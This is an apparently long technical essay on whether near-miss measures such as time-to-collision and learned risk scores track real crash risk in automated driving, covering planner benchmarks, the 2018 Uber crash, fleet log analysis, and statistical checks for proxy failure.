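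A limit on a near-miss measure is easier to explain to a regulator than a penalty weight, and developers can set separate limits for pedestrians, junctions and rear-end conflicts. But the limit applies to an average, and training doesn't reward the policy for going further below it. If risky driving saves time, the policy will tend to take as much risk as the limit allows, and it may do so where a near miss is most likely to become a crash. The limit also does nothing about crashes that the measure fails to record.

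### Time-to-collision in planner benchmarks

Near-miss terms also influence training through benchmarks, because developers choose and tune their systems to get high scores. NAVSIM, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. The planner receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path for the next four seconds. The benchmark then scores this path as

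$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.$$

$NC$ falls to zero for an at-fault collision with another road user, and $DAC$ falls to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. $EP$ measures progress and $C$ measures comfort. The $TTC$ term is 1 if projected TTC stays above a set limit and 0 otherwise, so a single drop below the limit removes up to 42 percent of the score for that scene.

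Some planners train on these terms directly. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, learned to predict the scores of thousands of candidate paths and choose among them. The TTC term is therefore both a training target and part of the score used to evaluate the planner.

In NAVSIM, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does, and the planner cannot revise its own path during the four-second simulation. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions determine what it encounters next, so small errors can build up. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao et al., 2025) addressed part of this gap by also testing planners from artificial viewpoints near where their first path might have taken them. Across planners, the resulting scores had an $R^2$ of 0.8 with closed-loop simulation scores, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier open-loop method.

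These correlations support using the benchmark to rank planners, but they do not show how well its TTC term predicts collisions. Closed-loop scores also combine several terms, often including TTC, so two scores can agree partly because they share terms. A direct test would compare planners' TTC results with their closed-loop collision rates, with a separate comparison for planners trained on the TTC term.

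*NeuroNCAP* (2024), by Ljungbergh and colleagues, tested planners with good open-loop results in realistic closed-loop simulations of emergencies, such as a vehicle stopped in the lane ahead, and found serious failures. These failures are a reason for caution, but the planners had not been trained for NAVSIM, so the failures are better evidence about open-loop testing in general than about NAVSIM's TTC term.

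### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Engineers can make a similar mistake when they tune a system by hand. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes how Uber designed the car to avoid false alarms and harsh manoeuvres.

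The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her previous movements whenever the classification changed, so it never correctly predicted her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second at this point, a delay it called "action suppression", so that the system could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision without exceeding set limits on deceleration and on how quickly braking could build up. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber also disabled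 the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the force of a collision it could not avoid.

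The one-second delay in Uber's software reduced harsh braking for false alarms but also delayed braking in real emergencies. Anyone judging the car only by its harsh-braking rate would have counted the delay as an improvement. This is the same trade-off as in the causal form of Goodhart's law. However, the NTSB did not find that Uber had trained the software on a near-miss measure, so the case is evidence about a design trade-off, not about reinforcement learning.

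### A risk score learned from everyday driving

If fixed thresholds are easy to game, a score that accounts for the situation might be a better target. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) presents the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM), which learns what gaps are normal in each situation without needing crash or near-crash labels for training.

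A neural network receives the context $X$, such as speeds, directions and vehicle sizes, and in some versions the weather and recent movements. It predicts the distribution of gaps $S$ that road users normally keep in that context. Training adjusts the network to make the gaps in recordings of ordinary driving as probable as possible. The risk score for an actual gap $s$ is

$$M = \log_{10}\!\left[\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln P(S > s \mid X)}\right].$$

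The quantity in brackets is the number of similar encounters that gives an even chance of seeing no gap smaller than $s$. If one gap in 1,000 would normally be smaller than $s$, that number is 693 and the score is 2.84. Jiao and colleagues set the danger threshold for one version at 2.52, which corresponds to about one gap in 480 being smaller than $s$.

They tested the measure on 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes from the SHRP2 study of everyday driving. For comparison, they used 3,777 safe periods when other vehicles or people were near the same cars. The table compares a basic GSSM, trained on motorway lane changes, with a two-dimensional form of TTC. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

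| Result | GSSM | Two-dimensional TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Precision when catching at least 80% of events | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Precision when catching at least 90% of events | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Median warning time at best overall accuracy | 2.60 s | 2.83 s |
| Detected events with at least 1.5 s of warning | 81.9% | 86.0% |

GSSM was more accurate than TTC, especially when it had to catch nearly every event, but TTC gave slightly earlier warnings. GSSM's accuracy advantage was smallest in rear-end conflicts, which made up over two thirds of the events. In these conflicts, a fuller version of GSSM had a precision of 93.0 percent when catching at least 90 percent of events, compared with 90.6 percent for TTC. In conflicts with vehicles in the next lane, TTC could not catch 90 percent of events at any threshold.

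False alarms would be far more common on real roads than these percentages suggest, because about 41 percent of the test samples were dangerous events. At the 90 percent setting, GSSM's precision implies that it raised a false alarm in about 14 percent of the safe periods. If one encounter in 1,000 were dangerous, that rate would produce more than 150 false alarms for every correct warning, and TTC would produce about twice as many at the same setting. A developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more real dangers.

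### Learning from comparisons

GSSM treats an unusually small gap as dangerous, so a dangerous gap will look normal on a motorway where most drivers tailgate. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and proposes a method that learns from pairs of moments. The developer needs to know which moment in each pair is riskier, but doesn't have to put a number on the risk.

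The pairs come from three sources. In the first, both moments come from the same crash or near-crash, before the closest point, and the method assumes the later one is riskier. In the second, one moment comes from such an event and the other from normal driving, and the method assumes the moment from the event is riskier. In the third, the researchers change one quantity in a recorded situation, for instance by shortening the gap, and label the altered version as riskier.

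If the network gives two moments scores of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model's probability that the first is riskier is

$$P(1 \text{ is riskier}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

Training raises the probability of the correct answer in each pair. The pairs determine only the order of the scores, so the method also assigns a fixed high score to moments close to impact.

Li and colleagues trained the network on 180 conflict sequences and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study. On held-out 100-Car events, its precision when catching at least 90 percent of conflicts was 99.4 percent, compared with 97.2 percent for GSSM and 65.4 percent for two-dimensional TTC. They then tested it on SHRP2, counting only crashes as dangerous events.

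| Result on SHRP2 crashes | Comparison method | GSSM | Two-dimensional TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision when catching at least 80% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Precision when catching at least 90% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0% |
| Mean warning time with at least 90% precision | 5.96 s | 2.63 s | 1.83 s |

The zeros for TTC probably mean that no threshold caught enough crashes. The comparison method was no more precise than GSSM at these settings, so its main advantage was earlier warning.

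Part of that advantage may come from how the researchers measured warning time. They counted from the first moment the score crossed the threshold, even if it later dropped back, whereas Jiao and colleagues counted from the last crossing before impact. The comparison method also learned to score every moment of a conflict recording above normal driving, including early moments when little may have been wrong. A score that is high from the start of a recording gets a long warning time. Li and colleagues show an example in which the score falls when the danger temporarily eases, which is evidence that it does more than recognise conflict recordings. However, one example cannot show how often this happens.

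### Is the test circular?

Near-crashes made up 96 percent of the dangerous events in the GSSM test. Detecting them shows that a score agrees with the people who labelled them, which is weaker evidence than predicting crashes. If the labellers were more likely to count an event when the driver braked hard than when the driver never reacted, a score could miss the events without a reaction and still do well.

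Jiao and colleagues' method avoids circularity in training, because GSSM learns only from normal driving. The main difficulty is in the test. SHRP2 does not record which nearby vehicle or person was involved in each conflict, so the researchers identified it by a vote among the measures they were testing. The vote included four older measures and at least six versions of GSSM. The researchers excluded 2,284 of the 4,875 events because the vote gave no clear answer or the data were inadequate.

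The researchers use this filter because the sensors may never have recorded the other party, and testing against the wrong vehicle would be misleading. That is a fair reason to exclude some events, but the filter can also remove events in which most of the measures failed to detect the danger, which would make all of them look better. Having people identify the other party from video in a sample of the excluded events would show how much this affects the results.

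The comparison method depends on event labels in training as well. Li and colleagues trained it on one source of pairs at a time, using 60 percent of the training events. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.91 and 0.90 with the two sources based on conflict recordings, but only 0.61 with the altered situations, which need no event labels. Most of what the network learned therefore came from events that people had marked as crashes or near-crashes.

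Li and colleagues' best answer to the charge of circularity is their second test, which used crashes from SHRP2, a study whose data were not used in training. It shows that the score can detect real crashes as they develop. However, most SHRP2 crashes were minor, so the test provides little evidence about deaths. It also doesn't show that a car with a lower average score will crash less often, which a developer needs to know before training on the score.

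### Using a learned score as a target

Jiao and colleagues suggest using GSSM as a penalty or constraint when a car plans its path, or as a safety shield that warns of dangerous actions before the car takes them. Unlike TTC, this would penalise tailgating at equal speed, provided the gap was unusually small for the traffic. But a policy can also lower its GSSM score by changing the context. A 10-metre gap may be rare on an open road but normal in dense traffic, so joining dense traffic can make the same gap look safer. GSSM is based on the assumption that smaller gaps mean more risk within one context, not that equal scores mean equal crash risk in different contexts.

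A neural network also makes errors that a formula does not. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee reliable scores when sensor data are noisy or slightly altered. During ordinary monitoring such errors are scattered, but training a policy to lower the score will steer it toward situations in which the network underestimates the danger. Retraining the network on the policy's own driving could correct some of these errors, but it could also make them worse. GSSM learns what is normal from its training data, so if a fleet habitually followed too closely, GSSM would learn to treat small gaps as normal.

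Developers can reduce this risk by training GSSM only on human driving and evaluating the policy with a measure that was not used to train it. The strongest such measure before release is the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, provided the simulated road users react realistically and sometimes fail to react.

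## How proxy failure shows in logged data

After release, an operator's logs contain near misses and at least a few crashes, so the operator can check whether the near-miss measure still tracks harm. Several patterns in the logs suggest that it does not, but each can also occur when it does.

### A ratio that shifts between versions

The most direct check compares the crash-to-near-miss ratio of two software versions. Suppose versions A and B drive equal distances on similar roads.

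| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 400 | 200 |
| Crashes | 8 | 8 |
| Crashes per 100 near misses | 2 | 4 |

If the ratio were the same for both versions, each crash would have a 200 in 600 chance of belonging to B, so B should have about 5.3 of the 16 crashes. The probability that B has 8 or more is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{16-k} \approx 0.13.$$

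If the ratio were constant, a result at least this bad would therefore occur about one time in eight. With 16 crashes on each version and the same proportions, the probability falls to about 4 percent. An analyst who would have been just as interested in a falling ratio should double both probabilities, which puts even the one for the larger sample above the usual 5 percent level.

With a probability of 0.13, the ratio may still have changed, since the 95 percent interval for B's ratio runs from about 0.7 to 6 times A's. If B's ratio is twice A's, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of detecting the difference with 16 crashes in total and a 57 percent chance with 32. An 80 percent chance requires about 55 crashes, or 28 million km per version at one crash per million km. At Waymo's rate of serious crashes, collecting that many would take about 2.5 billion miles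 per version, so in practice the check has to use minor crashes.

In this example, B is no more dangerous per kilometre than A. The higher ratio means halving near misses brought no visible benefit, perhaps because B avoided only the harmless ones.

The ratio can also shift because the fleet has moved to different roads. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) gives age-weighted crash rates from the SHRP2 study that work out to 3.6 minor crashes per severe crash on freeways and 8.4 on other roads. Before attributing the shift to the update, an operator should compare versions on the same kinds of road and run the same detection software on both sets of recordings.

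### Events just on the safe side of a threshold

A system tuned to avoid a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds may learn to let TTC fall to 1.6 seconds but no lower. An analyst can detect this by plotting the lowest TTC of every encounter and looking for a surplus of events just above the threshold. In the invented example below, two updates each halve the number of near misses over the same distance.

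| Lowest TTC | Old version | Update that shifts events | Update that removes events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 s | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 s | 120 | 20 | 60 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 s | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Near misses (under 1.5 s) | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The shifting update does not change the closest encounters but moves 100 mild ones across the near-miss threshold. This check needs no crash data, so a developer can run it within days of an update.

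A pile-up of events at 1.6 seconds can be harmless if engineers chose that value as a safety margin and the system keeps to it. The number of events below 0.5 seconds helps to distinguish this case from proxy failure, because a real improvement should reduce those events too. In Stroeve's aircraft simulations, successful avoidance left wide vertical margins, which is the opposite of a pile-up.

### Crashes with no near miss before them

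If the measure covers the ways a system crashes, most crashes should have a flagged event in the seconds before contact. An analyst can match crashes to flagged events by vehicle and time, then count the crashes without a match. When there are few crashes, even a perfect match is weak evidence. If all of the first 20 crashes have a flagged event, the true share without one could still be as high as 14 percent.

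*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) lists 18 actual contacts during 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator behind the wheel. In 14 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. A near-miss measure that covered only the road ahead could have missed the other vehicle's approach in all 14.

Rear-end crashes may not be the fault of the car that is hit, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind. But they can also happen because the car in front brakes unexpectedly, so an operator should check whether their rate rises after an update. Mismatched clocks or lost files can also produce false cases.

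Crashes caused by a perception failure are more worrying. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports on nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A near-miss log based on the same perception would have been missing data in these cases.

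### Near misses that fall while injuries do not

An update may remove low-speed conflicts and leave the high-speed ones, or prevent one kind of crash while causing another. Near misses then fall, but injuries and insurance claims do not.

An analyst can check for proxy failure by plotting near-miss and crash rates against mileage for the same vehicles and dates, but chance can easily hide a real improvement. If a fleet averages 20 injury crashes a year and an update halves that average to 10, there is still about a one in 12 chance of 15 or more crashes the next year, which would look like a fall of a quarter at most. Claims can also arrive months after a crash, so the analyst should sort them by crash date and wait until most have come in.

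### Trends that reverse when roads are separated

A fleet's near-miss rate can fall because it has moved to easier roads. In this invented example, each version drives a million kilometres.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| City driving | 800,000 km | 400,000 km |
| City near misses per 10,000 km | 10 | 12 |
| Motorway driving | 200,000 km | 600,000 km |
| Motorway near misses per 10,000 km | 2 | 2.4 |
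| All near misses per 10,000 km | 8.4 | 6.2 |

The new version's near-miss rate is 20 percent higher on both kinds of road but 26 percent lower overall. This is Simpson's paradox, and splitting the data by road type reveals it.

Goodall's 2023 study found a similar problem in real crash data. Tesla published crash rates for cars using Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, and for cars using only active safety features such as automatic braking. From mid-2018 to early 2021, the Autopilot rate was 43 percent lower on average. But 93 percent of Autopilot driving was on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30 percent of the other driving. Goodall adjusted for this using the SHRP2 driving study, in which drivers crashed twice as often per mile off freeways, and the difference shrank to 10 percent. In two of the 11 quarters, the adjustment made the Autopilot rate the higher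 one. For the second quarter of 2019, it raised the Autopilot rate from 30.6 to 49.4 crashes per 100 million miles, and the rate without Autopilot from 45.7 to 46.3.

The adjustment depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Goodall used SHRP2's severe and police-reportable crashes, whereas Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. In SHRP2, the rate of airbag crashes was slightly higher on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) than elsewhere (26). Using those rates would have widened Autopilot's advantage to about 47 percent, but they come from only about nine crashes, too few to refute Goodall's result.

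Separate human crash benchmarks for freeways and surface streets make it easier to analyze automated fleets' data by road type. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, calculated these rates for several American cities because earlier benchmarks covered only surface streets.

Splitting the data by road type can also mislead. If a software update makes a car choose safer routes, that choice is part of the update's benefit, but a comparison within each road type leaves it out. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the software or the operator's business plans changed the mix of roads.

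### How recording triggers select events

All these checks depend on the log being a fair record of what happened. But most logs contain only events that met some trigger, such as hard braking, so the trigger determines which dangers an analyst can study.

*Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) counts six kinds of event as near misses, including braking or accelerating harder than 6 m/s², exceeding the speed limit by 20 km/h or more, and the vehicle's own warnings of a forward collision, a lane departure or a short following distance. If the manufacturer changes when the collision warning sounds, the near-miss count changes even if everyone drives the same way. The braking threshold is twice Google's and more than three times the New Jersey study's, so braking at 4 m/s² would count as a near miss in those two studies but not in this one.

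A trigger that depends on the driver's reaction will also capture attentive drivers more often than distracted ones. Olleja and colleagues note that distraction contributed to 6.3 percent of the 685 cut-in events they sampled from. In random samples of SHRP2 driving, visually distracting activities were at least twice as common. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and drivers may put their phones away in difficult traffic, but the gap is consistent with the search missing distracted drivers who never braked.

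Counting rules can change long after the event. In January 2023 Tesla revised its past safety reports, saying it had found events with no airbag or restraint deployment, events counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. Goodall (2024) compared the old and new figures in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*. The changes in Autopilot's quarterly crash rate ranged from a 10.8 percent decrease to a 12.7 percent increase, all for driving that had already taken place. An operator who compares one software version's figures from before such a revision with another's from after it could mistake the effect of the revision for the effect of a software update.

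Goodall also used a consistency check that works on any revised log. Tesla had merged its categories for driving with and without active safety features. A combined rate has to lie between the rates of its parts, but in eight of 11 quarters the new rate was higher than both old ones. Some crashes or miles must therefore have been reclassified, added or removed, but Goodall could not tell which from the published figures.

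### Collisions that an intervention prevented

During testing, a human operator takes over when the car seems about to hit something. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which analysed crash reports from test vehicles, points out that a crash prevented this way leaves no crash report. The more reliably operators intervene, the less the crash record reflects how the software drives.

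Crash logs can also miss software failures when members of the public supervise the driving. According to Reuters' *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, two former employees who labelled video for Tesla described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because Full Self-Driving had not recognised pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the clips, and they cannot show how often this happens. Still, each such event would count as a success in a crash log because the driver prevented the crash.

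Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened in Waymo's Phoenix driving if operators had not taken over, and found 29 contacts in addition to the 18 that occurred. If the simulations were right, operators prevented 62 percent of all contacts. Better training that raised this share to 80 percent would cut recorded contacts by almost half without any change to the software.

The prevented contacts were also of a different kind.

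| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| All | 18 | 29 |
| With an actual or expected airbag deployment | 3 | 5 |

An operator can stop the car from pulling out in front of someone but can do little about a driver approaching from behind. The crash record alone would therefore have made being hit from behind look like almost the only problem, and it would have omitted five of the eight most severe events.

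Takeover counts are also a weak proxy for collisions. In simulation, more than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no contact, so the 29 that did came from at least 29,000. An operator who tried to reduce takeovers would mostly be working on events unrelated to collisions.

### Sampling the driving that nothing flagged

Analysts can find out what a trigger misses by reviewing random clips of driving that it did not flag. Suppose a fleet averaging 25 mph has one flagged near miss every 1,000 miles, or one per 14,400 ten-second clips. If reviewers watch 3,000 random clips and find no missed near miss, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one per 1,000 clips, so there could still be 14 missed near misses for every flagged one. Reviewers would need to watch about 43,000 clips, or 120 hours of video, to show that missed near misses do not outnumber flagged ones. Analysts can reduce this number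 by sampling more heavily at junctions or in poor light and then weighting the results.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) compares takeovers with other driving sampled from the same drive. For each takeover that occurred while the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, it selects up to two stretches in which the driver did not touch the controls and no takeover followed within 60 seconds. It matches starting speeds to within 5 m/s where possible, but relaxes this limit for 37.4 percent of the comparison stretches. Without the comparison, an analyst could not tell whether closing speeds before takeovers were unusual for the drive.

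The design follows each case only until the driver takes over, so it cannot show whether a collision would have occurred. It also excludes vehicles that the sensors missed, because it requires the sensors to have tracked the vehicle ahead for at least 90 percent of a four-second window. Those missed vehicles can be found only with raw video or an independent sensor, such as a roadside camera.

Knipling also suggests correcting the data by weighting recorded events until their profile matches that of real crashes. This works only for kinds of event that the log contains in reasonable numbers. In the truck data described earlier, the one event caused by a sleeping driver would need a weight of about 35 to match the share of serious crashes with that cause, and it would have to represent every sleeping driver. Vehicle failures caused no recorded events, so weighting cannot account for them.

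### Replaying events without the intervention

Replay tries to recover the collision that an intervention prevented. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo does it:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position and motion at the moment of takeover and runs the software version that was driving at the time.
2. If the simulated car never overlaps the recorded path of another road user, the event counts as no contact.
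3. If they overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other person's recorded behaviour, and the simulator checks again.
4. If contact remains, analysts estimate its severity from the speed, the angle and the object struck.

The third step prevents false collisions. Suppose the car starts slowing for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over and drives on. The driver behind never had to brake, so a replay without the takeover could show a rear-end collision if it kept that driver's recorded path.

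The result depends on how quickly the simulated person reacts. Schwall and colleagues used models that give a single response to each situation, and they acknowledge that later models could change some outcomes. Running each event with a range of reaction times would give a probability of contact instead of a yes or no. Waymo's models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether the simulated person reacts better than a real one would.

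Replay can start only from a recorded event, and it is most reliable over a few seconds. In Olleja and colleagues' simulations, the car kept a constant speed from the moment the real driver had braked. In one event, it was already overtaking the other vehicle by the time the driver model detected the cut-in, so the model was applied to a situation the real driver never faced.

### Fixed definitions and outside records

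An operator can avoid many false trends by storing raw measurements and recalculating near misses for every version of the system with the same rule. When engineers improve the rule, they can apply both the old and new rules for a while to see how much of any change comes from the rule. A sensor change can still create a false trend, because better sensors detect more near misses. The rule for attributing crashes also needs to stay the same. Tesla, for example, counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if Autopilot was switched off less than five seconds before impact, and a shorter limit would make the system look safer.

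Police records and insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on the operator's triggers, but the crash definitions being compared have to match. Reuters found that Tesla had compared FSD crashes in which airbags deployed with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. This exaggerated FSD's safety threefold. The federal data also covered airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made a fair comparison.

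*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses both a strict and a loose test of whether a crash was reportable to the police, because the definition is uncertain. A conclusion that holds under both tests does not depend on which one is chosen. The study compares the types of crash that automated and human-driven vehicles have, so it does not need mileage data, which few companies publish. According to the study, towing, vehicle occupancy and differences in how operators record driverless operation can distort the comparison. Without mileage, the comparison also cannot show whether a fleet with the same mix of crashes as human drivers has twice as many per mile.

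For this reason, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that adjust for exposure above incident reports. It also cites RAVE, a checklist for researchers that includes matching crashes and mileage by place, road type and driving conditions.

Linkage cannot recover unreported crashes, and companies' own records may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes involving FSD. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it examined.

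### Judging new software on old logs

Developers would like to use existing logs to predict how a new version will behave, but the old version's choices shaped those logs. *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that nobody can directly measure the probability of a collision under a policy that was not in use. It proposes swapping policies in simulation instead, which again raises the question of how realistic the simulated road users are.

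Statisticians have a method that needs no simulator. It gives more weight to recorded encounters in which the old version happened to act as the new one would. If $h_i$ is the harm in encounter $i$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a version takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the estimated harm per encounter under the new version is

$$\hat{H}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}.$$

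Suppose the old version of the driving software keeps its speed in 1 percent of certain situations and the new version does so in 50 percent. Each recorded case of keeping speed then counts 50 times, and a case with two such decisions in a row counts 2,500 times, so a few encounters can determine the estimate. If the old version always braked, the log contains no cases of keeping speed to weight. This is common because driving software is often designed to make the same choice given the same inputs.

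Testing new software on old near misses is also biased if engineers used those events to improve the software. Schwall and colleagues could have replayed the 2019 takeovers with Waymo's latest software, but they chose not to present such results because lessons from the same events had already helped improve it. A developer can make the test fairer by withholding some events from the engineers, but the replay still covers only situations that the old version got into. If a new version avoids 90 of 100 old near misses, the replay shows a 90 percent improvement even if the new version would cause 90 others in traffic.

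The operator can find those only by letting the new version drive. Assigning it at random to a small part of the fleet gives both versions the same mix of roads and weather, and a monitor like Åsljung's can limit the harm if the new version is worse. By the ratio calculation, each version would still need about 28 crashes before the operator had a good chance of noticing that near misses now indicated a different crash risk.
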